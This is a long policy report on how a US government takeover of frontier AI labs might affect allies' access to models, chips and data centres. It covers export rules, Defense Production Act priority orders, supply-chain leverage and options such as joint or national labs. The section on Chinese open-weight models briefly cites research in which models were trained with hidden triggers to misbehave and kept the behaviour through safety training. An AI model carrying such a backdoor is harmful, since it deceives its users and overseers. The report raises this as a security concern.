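All of this applies to command over the lab, and much less to ownership. A small shareholding might make a government slightly more reluctant to stop foreign sales, and a wholly state-owned company told to make a profit would probably still sell abroad. A secret military project is the worst case for allies because it might never offer them a product and would probably exclude their citizens from its staff. The June order did something similar for two weeks when it locked Anthropic's foreign researchers out of Mythos 5, including people who might have helped fix the problem.

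### Tiers of access

A government that controlled the labs would probably not treat all foreigners alike. *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors that came out in the same week as the ban, expects access to depend on a country's alliance with the United States. Key reports that it puts Britain in the top tier because of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and most European countries in the second. Extended to the rest of the world, the tiers under a state-run lab might look like this:

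| Tier | Likely members | What they might get |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence partners** | Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | The newest models, for security agencies and a few vital industries |
| **Treaty allies** | Most of NATO, Japan and South Korea | Older or more restricted versions, mainly for cyber defence |
| **Paying customers** | Companies and ministries in other friendly countries | Commercial models with strong safeguards, which Washington could withdraw |
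| **None** | China, Russia and other rivals | Nothing, except what they could steal or copy |

The June episode only weakly supports this ranking. Britain had access to Mythos before the EU did, as the ranking would predict. But the order made no exception for intelligence partners, and the 26 June exemption covered more than 100 US companies and agencies and no foreign ones. Officials were worried and in a hurry, and they distinguished only between Americans and everyone else. Tiers take time to negotiate, so they are more likely to govern routine access than access in a crisis, when an ally may need the model most.

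Weapons sales suggest that even close allies may not get access to the most advanced models. From the late 1990s Congress barred exports of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, so Japan could not buy it despite wanting to. The United States later sold Japan the F-35, which it had developed with several allies from the start. If frontier models followed the same pattern, the United States might keep the best one for itself and sell allies another designed for export.

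An ally that receives new models late can be at a disadvantage even if it is never refused access. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks apart. At that pace, an agency that received every version three months late would always be about one version behind. The delay would hardly matter for drafting reports, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence, because an attacker with the newest model might find flaws that the defender's older model had missed.

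### Could a treaty make access more secure?

There is a serious argument that allies would be safer if a government owned the labs. Anthropic's offer to ENISA lost its value as soon as the Commerce Department objected, and no contract with the company could have prevented that. A treaty would bind the US government, which has the power to cut allies off. Government ownership could also protect allies from a lab's own choices. In September Anthropic reportedly declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute Mythos 5.1 to test, although similar US organizations received it (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). A government that controlled the lab could order it to supply the model.

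The US government has kept some promises of this kind. The American military owns and runs the GPS satellites, and in 1983 President Reagan offered their signal to civilian users around the world. It has been free ever since. But the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, while its own forces and those of its allies used a more precise one. GPS is also easier to share than an AI model, because another receiver adds no load to the satellites, while every question to a model uses computing power that the owner could use for something else.

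Nuclear weapons are a less comfortable precedent, and perhaps a closer one. On the day the controls ended, the CIA director compared the abilities of the most advanced models to those of nuclear weapons. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their work on the atomic bomb, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project. A year later the two leaders agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which forbade sharing the technology with any other country. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec agreement. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. After Congress changed the law, cooperation resumed in 1958 under an agreement that is still in force.

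The 1940s promise was a secret understanding between two leaders, and it did not last long after they left power. The 1958 agreement had the support of Congress, and by then Britain had weapons research worth exchanging. An ally that wanted secure access to a nationalized lab's models would therefore need more than a president's promise, and having something the United States wanted in return would help.

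The United States could make such a promise without a takeover. In 2024 it exempted Britain and Australia from licences for much of its defence trade, most of which involves goods from private manufacturers. It could do the same for frontier models by promising not to apply export controls to named allies. The 2024 exemption excludes a list of technologies, though, and a nervous administration might want to put the best models on a similar list. Ownership would add the power to order delivery of the models. That would be valuable if labs refused to serve allies, but for most of 2026 they were eager to serve them.

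The wording of a treaty would matter as much as who owned the lab. Governments usually insist on an exception for national security, the stated reason for the June order. A minimum notice period might be more realistic than a ban on suspensions. With 90 days' notice instead of 90 minutes, a hospital could at least move to another model. The treaty would also have to specify which version allies receive and how soon, or the owner could comply by supplying last year's model.

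An ally's access would be most secure if it held a copy of the weights and ran the model on its own computers, where the US government couldn't switch it off. But a government that had taken over its labs to keep the weights from leaking would probably refuse to send copies abroad.

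## Allied access to chips and data centres

An ally that got a copy of a model's weights would still need chips to run it, and most of those chips belong to American companies. A state project would also need those chips, along with electricity and cloud capacity. Foreign customers could therefore lose computing power, even with their contracts still in force, if the project's orders were filled first.

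### Where the chips are and who owns them

The United States has about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute, China 15% and the EU less than 5%, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) by the Japanese bank MUFG, which drew on figures from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. All other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, share the remaining 5% or so.

The Gulf's share of the world's AI computing power is small but could grow quickly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, the two purchases would add only about 1% to the world's total. But G42 plans a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a main user of the first gigawatt.

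According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures count compute by owner, wherever it is located, so a Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts as Microsoft's. Allied governments own very little compute. Chavez (2024) reported in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* that France was adding about 1,500 AI chips to its state-owned Jean Zay supercomputer, which is fewer than a tenth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.

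OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a government that took them over would acquire mainly leases rather than chips. To get more computing power, it would have to outbid the cloud companies' other customers or displace them.

The customers who lose compute to a state project need not be foreign. Epoch AI points out that the top labs don't use a lot of the world's AI compute, and much of the rest runs things like search and advertising. A state project could grow for a while by taking compute from American advertisers. But unlike a Spanish ministry, those advertisers can complain to Congress, so officials might find it easier to make the ministry wait. The amount of compute available to divert may also shrink, because the top labs could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

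The government would probably want to keep a secret project's chips in guarded buildings on American soil. This would not affect data centres in Europe and Asia at first. But a cloud company that gave up its Virginia sites to the project might move American customers to Frankfurt, where they would compete with German customers for space.

### How a priority order works

Title I of the Defense Production Act already lets the US president require companies to accept federal contracts and perform them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department runs the system that applies this power to most industrial goods and services, which would include chips and cloud computing. Energy has separate rules, and the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), due for publication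 on 4 December, sets out how that department will place priority orders for energy.

An agency puts a rating on a contract for an approved defence programme, either DO (ordinary) or DX (the highest). The supplier must normally accept the order, and it can't refuse just because it has already promised the goods to an unrated customer. It then reschedules other work as needed to meet the government's delivery date, and passes the rating on to its American suppliers so that they do the same. The 2024 commission that called for an AI Manhattan Project wanted the project to have a DX rating.

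The government could do all of this without owning a lab, because a rated order could also support a private company's military contract. But a takeover would give it a permanent reason to use this power, and to use it on a far larger scale.

Customers who have to wait may have no remedy, because the Act protects suppliers, at least in American courts, from damages for delays that result from obeying a rated order.

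The legal limits on this power are fairly loose. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. A House bill, which a committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026, would go further and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. But presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, so the bill might not stop a determined president.

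The Act is also close to expiring. The stopgap law that the president signed on 2 September extends it only to 11 December 2026, according to the text that the Senate Appropriations Committee published as *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). When the Act's powers lapsed in 2025, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thought they could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones. Congress has renewed the Act many times, so a long gap is unlikely.

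### What allies can ask for

Allied governments can also ask for priority. The Department of War has signed Security of Supply Arrangements with 18 countries: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Under these arrangements, each side agrees to consider the other's requests for faster delivery of defence goods. Canada has a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department that works in much the same way. France, Poland, Taiwan and the Gulf states are not among the 18.

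The United States' security of supply arrangements with other countries create no legal obligations for either government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021). Any foreign buyer may apply for priority in the United States, but countries with an arrangement get preferential treatment. Once American officials approve a request and rate the order, the American supplier must prioritize it. Companies in partner countries have no equivalent obligation, because the Defense Production Act has no force abroad. Some partner countries have codes of conduct under which companies volunteer to make "every reasonable effort" to help, in the words of a Department of War announcement about Estonia.

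Suppose an American company ships 20,000 AI chips a month. An American cloud firm has 40,000 on order, and the German defence ministry is next in line with an order for 10,000. A state project then places a DX order for 60,000 chips for delivery within three months.

| What happens | When Germany has all its chips |
|---|---|
| **There is no state project** | Middle of the third month |
| **The project goes first and Germany's order is unrated** | Middle of the sixth month |
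| **The project goes first and Germany's order has a DO rating** | Middle of the fourth month |

A rating would cut the German ministry's delay from three months to one, because its order would be filled before the American cloud firm's. The benefit depends on how much output the project takes. If the project took a full year's output, the German order would arrive ten months late even with a rating.

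The ministry might also struggle to get the rating. Under the South Korean arrangement, as Defense and Munitions described it, the Pentagon decides whether a partner's programme qualifies and the Commerce Department then authorizes the rating. If the Pentagon also ran the AI project, it would be judging a rival claim on its own chips. The arrangements are also for defence, so a university or an ordinary company probably would not qualify. An allied power grid might, because the Act's definition of national defence covers aid to other countries' critical infrastructure.

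Taiwan's factories make most of the chips in question, yet the US government has no arrangement with Taiwan and cannot give Taiwanese companies rated orders. It would not need to, because Nvidia is American and officials could tell it whom to supply first after the chips left the factory.

### Export rules after November 2026

An ally with priority access to chips may still need US permission to import them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers. It put 18 close allies and partners in the top tier and capped sales to most other countries, including NATO members such as Poland. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May, before most of its requirements had taken effect.

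A new rule formally ended most of the tier system on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters under the new rule need a licence to send advanced chips to several groups of countries, including China, Russia and the Gulf states. The rule adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because officials suspect that chips sold there end up in China. Germany, Japan and most other close allies can generally buy chips for their own use without a licence.

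Singapore has a supply arrangement with the Pentagon and a new licence requirement from the Commerce Department. The requirement for the five added countries doesn't apply to buyers with American headquarters, although exporters must report those sales. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, which will tend to leave even more of the region's compute under American control.

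The rule reaches furthest into allied countries through its limits on remote access. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between two sites. It can also apply if the operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

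The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology. The rule's stated target is China, and it does not appear hostile to allies, but it lets the US government decide which customers a data centre in Osaka may serve with American chips.

A rule on chip sales to China shows how a government might put its own project first. Baker McKenzie reported that since January 2026, companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there have had to certify that the United States has enough supply. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the computing power they export may not exceed 50% of what they ship to American customers for domestic use. A US government short of chips could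 apply the same test to sales to allies. Unlike a priority order, such a cap would limit sales to foreign customers even if American companies, and not the project, were using the chips.

### American data centres on allied soil

A data centre in Frankfurt is under German jurisdiction even if Amazon owns it. German authorities can regulate it, tax it, search it with a warrant and, in an emergency, take control of it. In 2022 the German government put the local subsidiaries of Rosneft, a Russian oil company, under the trusteeship of a federal regulator. Rosneft kept ownership of the subsidiaries but lost the right to run them, and a German court upheld the decision even though the Russian state controlled Rosneft.

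The US government could not lawfully send a priority order to a German company, but it could pressure Amazon's headquarters, which could cut off foreign customers remotely. Even with access to the data centre, German officials might be unable to restart the service without Amazon's software, keys and engineers. American export rules also still apply to the chips once they are in Germany. If the German government handed them to a German operator, the US government could treat this as a transfer that needed its permission.

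Controlling a chipmaker's local headquarters can give a government little control over its chip supply, as the Dutch government learned in 2025. On 30 September it used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged most of its chips. Honda was cutting car production by the end of October, and the Dutch government suspended the veto order on 19 November.

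If the US government owned the data centre, the host state's position could weaken. Courts in most countries can seize property that a foreign state uses for business, but not property it uses for military or other official purposes. A state-owned American company that sold cloud services would probably get no special protection. A site that ran models for the US armed forces might be protected, so its owner would have a good reason to combine military and commercial work there.

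The two governments could also settle the matter in advance. Estonia keeps copies of essential government data in Luxembourg, in a data centre that a 2017 agreement protects much like an embassy. An American state project might want similar protection for its overseas sites. An ally hosting such a site could reasonably ask for a guaranteed share of the computing power in return.

### What allies could withhold

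Allies have their own hold on the project, because nobody can make frontier chips without them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between six and 59 manufacturers each. How soon the United States would feel a cutoff depends on the step, and these are rough estimates:

| Ally and what it supplies | When a cutoff would slow chip deliveries | What limits the threat |
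|---|---|---|
| **Taiwan:** TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips | Within weeks | Taiwan relies on American support against China |
| **South Korea:** SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside each chip | Weeks to a few months | Micron, an American company, makes it too |
| **Japan:** most of the light-sensitive chemicals for printing circuits | A few months, as stocks run down | Factories in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first |
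| **Netherlands:** ASML alone makes the most advanced printing machines | Months if it stopped repairs, a year or more if it only stopped sales | The machines' light sources come from California |

TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, which was making Nvidia's newest chips by late 2025. But those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so the factory offered little protection at the time.

Governments can impose this kind of restriction quickly. In July 2019, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, with three days' notice. But Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, and South Korea spent the next few years finding other suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. A joint European response would be slower. Under the EU's anti-coercion law, the Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, and member states then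 have eight to ten weeks to decide, before negotiations or countermeasures can begin.

A cutoff would also not affect the chips a state project already had. If the project expected its stock of compute to double every year and allies stopped all new supplies for six months, it would end the period with about 29% less compute than planned, but no less than it started with. An ally that lost its cloud service, by contrast, would be affected the same day. Restricting supplies is therefore less useful to an ally that needs access restored within a week than to one bargaining over the coming years, when a project that wants to keep growing will need every new generation of machines and memory.

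Nvidia supplies chips to US allies such as Japan and France as well as to the United States, so a halt in Taiwanese chip production would leave all of them short.

Allies could make a milder threat, to loosen their export controls on China. The German Marshall Fund argues that no export control regime for frontier AI can work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking equipment help keep China behind, and a US government that had taken over its labs to protect its lead would care a great deal about keeping those restrictions in place. Loosening them would cost ASML nothing and win it customers. But China would also gain, and most allied governments would be reluctant to help China just to get their own chips a few months sooner.

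## How allies could respond

Supply-chain pressure might restore an ally's access to American models, but it would not give the ally a frontier model of its own. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) describe countries without a frontier model as choosing between dependency and weakness. Such countries can rely on American or Chinese systems that a foreign government might cut off, or use less AI and fall behind.

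A US takeover of frontier AI developers would make it harder for allies to choose how to get advanced AI. They could bargain for a share in the American project, build frontier labs alone or with other middle powers, or use Chinese open-weight models. Most would probably try more than one of these.

### Bargaining for a share: Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain's dealings with the Manhattan Project show how hard such bargaining can be. In 1941 British scientists made the first convincing case that an atomic bomb was practical, and their government responded coolly when Roosevelt suggested working together. A year later the American effort was well ahead, and in January 1943 US officials cut back the information they shared with Britain.

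Churchill won back some of what Britain had lost in the Quebec Agreement that August. Each government promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on its secrets. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get from atomic energy after the war. In practice, Belfield notes, Britain and Canada mainly handed research and some scientists to an American project and had no part in its decisions.

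After the McMahon Act of 1946 ended the exchange of nuclear information with the United States, a small group of British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and the government spent about £100 million on it without a debate in Parliament. Britain also kept bargaining with the United States. In January 1948 it gave up its veto over American use of the bomb and let the United States take two years' worth of the Congolese uranium the two countries had been sharing, in return for limited technical information, none of it about making weapons.

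Britain's own progress on nuclear weapons did more to reopen the exchange than its concessions did. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, the year Sputnik made American leaders keener on allied help. In 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition only Britain met.

Some of this probably applies to AI. An ally that controls a scarce input can still get a bad deal for it, as Britain did for the uranium. People also carry knowledge home. William Penney, who led the British bomb project, had worked at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory. Researchers from allied countries who now work in American labs could do the same, unless a state project excluded them from the start.

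The comparison is much weaker on timing. Britain's first bomb closely followed the American design of 1945, and a seven-year-old design could still destroy a city. An AI lab working from seven-year-old knowledge in 2026 would build something like OpenAI's GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page. The 12 years that Britain waited for full exchange would be far too long in AI. The 1946 cutoff also did little immediate harm to the British economy, because British banks and hospitals did not depend on American nuclear technology.

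### What kind of share an ally might get

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly pay for a computing cluster and train frontier models on it. The United States would host and secure the cluster. The partnership would start with a pilot, then decide with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years, whether to expand. Members could use the models over the internet, or licensed bodies in each country could hold the weights.

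Allies would have little formal power. Belfield considers three voting rules (unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by funding), but all of them risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. More likely, the US government would consult its partners and then decide, and partners could object or leave. They might threaten to start a rival project, drawing on Dutch and East Asian chip suppliers, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia. Belfield doubts this threat would be very credible, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China.

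The US government would get help with the cost. China might also feel less threatened, because a surprise move against it would be harder to plan if the project had to report its training runs to several governments. Belfield thinks outright nationalization is very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions and seizing them would bring lawsuits. But if the government did own the labs, it could still invite allies into a partnership like this one.

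Allies have won voting rights in an American-led project before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Votes depended on expected use, which members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the interim agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

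The voting rules protected the allies by requiring another 12.5% of the votes, on top of the American share, for 14 important kinds of decision. The allies held 39.9% in total, so any group of them with more than 27.4% could block such a decision. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could override all of Western Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%.

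Intelsat took about two years to negotiate and another five to cover every continent, even though the US government wanted partners, both for a hoped-for propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and because it needed ground stations in other countries. The need for chips might similarly lead the United States to seek partners in AI, and Forethought argues that it depends on its allies more for advanced AI than it did for satellites. But the world's armed forces built their own satellite systems, so Intelsat never had to share a military's best technology. A government that had nationalized its labs for military reasons would find the same openness much harder to accept.

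Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat to propose a project that would have a monopoly on AGI, designed so that no one country could use it to establish a dictatorship. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. Allies would therefore give up their own attempts to develop AGI in exchange for a minority vote. The value of that vote would depend on whether the US government honored it, since the computers would be on US soil.

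### Building a national lab

An ally that builds its own lab needs nobody's permission, but it does need a lot of money. Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for a single leading training run and for the computing cluster behind it:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One training run** | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| **One cluster** | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

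The projections start from estimates for xAI's Grok models and assume that growth will continue at its past rate, a factor of 2.4 a year for training runs and 1.9 for clusters. They leave out researchers' pay, and the memo includes a warning to treat them with caution.

On these figures, building the leading cluster every year from 2026 to 2028 would cost about $37 billion, or roughly a quarter of one percent of Germany's economic output over those years. A frontier lab also has to pay for failed experiments, several training runs a year and the computing that serves its users. According to the memo, these further costs mean that no single middle power could sustain a frontier programme without something like a wartime economy.

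Current spending suggests the gap is very large. According to figures Fortune published in October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year. The memo's 2026 cluster would cost less than 1% of that. The $740 billion overstates the price of competing, because much of it pays for cloud services, advertising and other business that a national lab would not need. But the memo's projections are closer to the cost of catching up once than to the cost of keeping up afterwards. In a plan discussed below, the European Commission puts the investment needed for European frontier AI at hundreds of billions of euros.

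Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is trying a cheaper route. Under the plan in its *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, up to ten European teams would compete for as much as €25 million each. After two years, up to three would get help raising as much as €1 billion each. A billion euros is about the price of one leading training run in 2026, but the winners would not be raising it until 2028.

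Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which a country supplies all its own data, chips, talent and energy, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies supply some of them. Strong sovereignty also takes more than money, and few countries have the people or the electricity for it. Frazier also worries that national projects would favour military uses and help cause the arms race that each government feared. Adding teams does raise the risk in most versions of the 2013 race model, although an allied lab would presumably feel little enmity towards an American one.

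In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal doubts that middle powers can catch up if models keep needing enormous amounts of capital and begin to improve themselves. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. A national lab a year behind the frontier could still be useful to an intelligence agency that mainly wants a model nobody else can switch off.

### Pooling with other middle powers

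Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries that share one training run can each pay much less. This is Abecassis and colleagues' main argument for a joint project. Their 29 signatories, many of them at Oxford or in France, want the project to include countries that have strong AI research but are too small to compete alone.

The pooled computing power would be modest at first. The memo counts 79,000 H100 equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. These totals cover only a fraction of the world's chips, which Epoch AI has since estimated at about 20 million, but the imbalance is probably real. The memo's argument depends mostly on the allies' computing power growing. It projects five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and 500,000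 chips working together could train a very large model. In July 2026, however, the European Commission still described the gigafactories as a future project.

The memo also presents an optimistic picture of the available talent. By its count, 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people born in Canada or India who now work in California, so it shows how many leading researchers a joint project could try to attract but is weak evidence of how many would move.

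The three designs for a shared project differ most in who would make the decisions:

| | US-led partnership (Belfield) | Middle-power project (Abecassis and colleagues) | Intelsat's first rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | The United States, democratic allies and companies | Middle powers only | The United States, Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia |
| **Who decides** | Probably the US government, after consultation | Appointed managers, with oversight by members | Members, with votes weighted by use |
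| **Check on the strongest member** | Partners can object or leave | No voting rule yet | Another 12.5% of votes for important decisions |
| **Main facilities** | In the United States | A few core sites in member countries | Shared satellites, with ground stations that members own |
| **What members get** | Access to models, and perhaps the weights | Licensed models and shared research | Satellite service, technical data and a return on investment |

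The memo's proposal is meant to avoid the slow search for consensus that has held back other multinational projects, but it leaves out a voting rule, which postpones the hardest argument. France and Germany would both want the main site, and a country that paid 5% of the cost might want a veto over military use. Airbus, one of the memo's examples, shows that European governments can settle such disputes and build something world-class, but it didn't deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003, more than 30 years after its founding.

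The memo assumes that a joint project would run on American-designed chips, so the project would still depend partly on the United States. If a nationalized US project put its own chip orders first, the joint project would have to wait. To avoid this, its members would need to buy their chips before nationalization or use their leverage over the supply chain to keep deliveries coming.

The project could be worthwhile even if it doesn't reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it would still train researchers, build shared data sets and give members more weight in negotiations. The British nuclear case supports the claim about negotiations.

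### Downloading a Chinese model

A Chinese open-weight model is by far the quickest and cheapest substitute. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte of memory, which fits on 13 H100 chips, so two standard eight-chip servers can run the model. The servers would cost well under $1 million, and a competent team could have them working within days. Serving a whole civil service would take many more servers, but far fewer than training a frontier model.

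Open models are good enough for much ordinary work. Abecassis and colleagues say in one passage that the best open models are more than six months behind closed ones, and in another that they are only three months behind on certain abilities. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were a fair substitute for Fable 5, but the German Marshall Fund thought them unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A ministry that lost its American model could therefore keep drafting and translating, but the loss would affect its cyber defence team much more.

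The supply of new open models could stop, though. The memo predicts that security agencies will oppose their release once they become dangerous enough. In China, that might happen sooner if the government responded to an American takeover by tightening control of its own labs. Allies would then be left with ageing models when they most needed a substitute.

The other objection is security. A model on a computer with no outside connection cannot send secrets to Beijing, but it could still write subtly flawed code. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a Chinese lab has done this to a model it released, but an ally would struggle to rule it out, just as it would with an American model from a state lab.

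The US government might also punish allies that choose Chinese models. In 2020, after American sanctions on the Chinese company Huawei and a long campaign of pressure, Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Using a Chinese model in a British intelligence agency would probably cause at least as much trouble with Washington. The US would find it harder to object to a German furniture company using one, because American start-ups use Chinese open models too. The availability of these models for commercial use could help every ally, since a US state lab that charged too much or imposed harsh terms would lose customers to them.

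### What governments did before and after June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June gave allied governments a reason to act, but many of the programmes they now cite are older:

| Date in 2026 | European measure | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **February** | Competition to build a large European model | Time on public supercomputers |
| **May** | Scaleup Europe Fund for technology companies | €5 billion, partly from private investors |
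| **3 June** | Technological sovereignty package | Mostly targets for attracting investment |
| **7 July** | Action plan on cybersecurity and AI | Mostly existing programmes |
| **2 December** | European Future AI Initiative | More than €1 billion of initial funding |

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026), which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, held a competition to build an AI model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, and the Commission has since chosen a winner. The investment fund, which covers other technologies as well as AI, was due to start investing in the autumn, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission backs €5 billion fund for AI and deep tech*.

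The EU's sovereignty package came out nine days before the suspension, so it cannot have been a response to it. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) presents two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with two strategies. The package's largest figures include €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €120 billion for semiconductors. According to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), these are mostly amounts the Commission hopes to mobilize by using public money to attract private capital. The main source of public money would be a fund in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

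In April, Warso (2026) complained in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that the EU builds its headline funding totals from money it has already committed.

The European Commission's July *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responded at least in part to the suspension. It promises guidance on how AI companies should give European organizations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The guidance would include emergency steps for when a company or a foreign government withdraws access, but it would place no new obligations on the companies. The Commission would also explore buying access jointly. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, found little in the plan beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access.

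The plan includes little firm funding. It lists €200 million for AI and cybersecurity research under the current EU budget, but says frontier AI would need hundreds of billions of euros. To narrow the gap, the Commission is consulting on a new equity fund. In *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, Gupta (2026) puts the planned fund at €50 billion and argues that the EU tends to miss its targets when it depends on private investors.

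The largest new commitment came on 2 December, when seven European countries launched a non-profit research lab. Planning for it also began before the suspension. Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes what appears to be the same project, from France, Germany and the Commission, with a launch planned for the first quarter of 2026. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* now gives an expected start date in the second quarter of 2027.

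According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), the lab would have 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, fewer than Meta used to train Llama 3. If they were H100s, they would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for one training run slightly larger than any that Belfield knew of in 2024. Newer chips would perform more, but the lab still could not match frontier developers through scale. It plans instead to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, which is probably a better use of the money. A day after the launch, eight large European companies pledged to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

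France and Germany have also changed some suppliers. The German Marshall Fund reports that France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision, and that its German counterpart has made a similar change. These decisions are weak evidence of a response to the suspension, since an agency needs far longer than two weeks to choose a new system. They also don't replace a frontier model, since Palantir's software is a tool for analysing large amounts of data.

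Britain and Canada had also begun investing in AI before the suspension. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in July 2025, and had set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. Canada announced a programme worth up to C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024. Their best-known reactions to the suspension were Britain's request for an exemption and Mark Carney's call to diversify, neither of which involved new spending.

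Allies could instead join a US-led coalition of the kind the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for at the G7 summit in June. According to the German Marshall Fund, their proposal included binding safety rules, agreed access to advanced models and chip controls that shut out adversaries. Joining would cost allies much less than building a lab, and it might suit countries that mainly want reliable access. It would also leave the technology under American control and protect the companies' foreign sales. If the US government later nationalized those companies, it would take over their central role in the coalition, and allies would lose the executives who had argued for including them.

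## Selling and regulating a state-owned developer abroad

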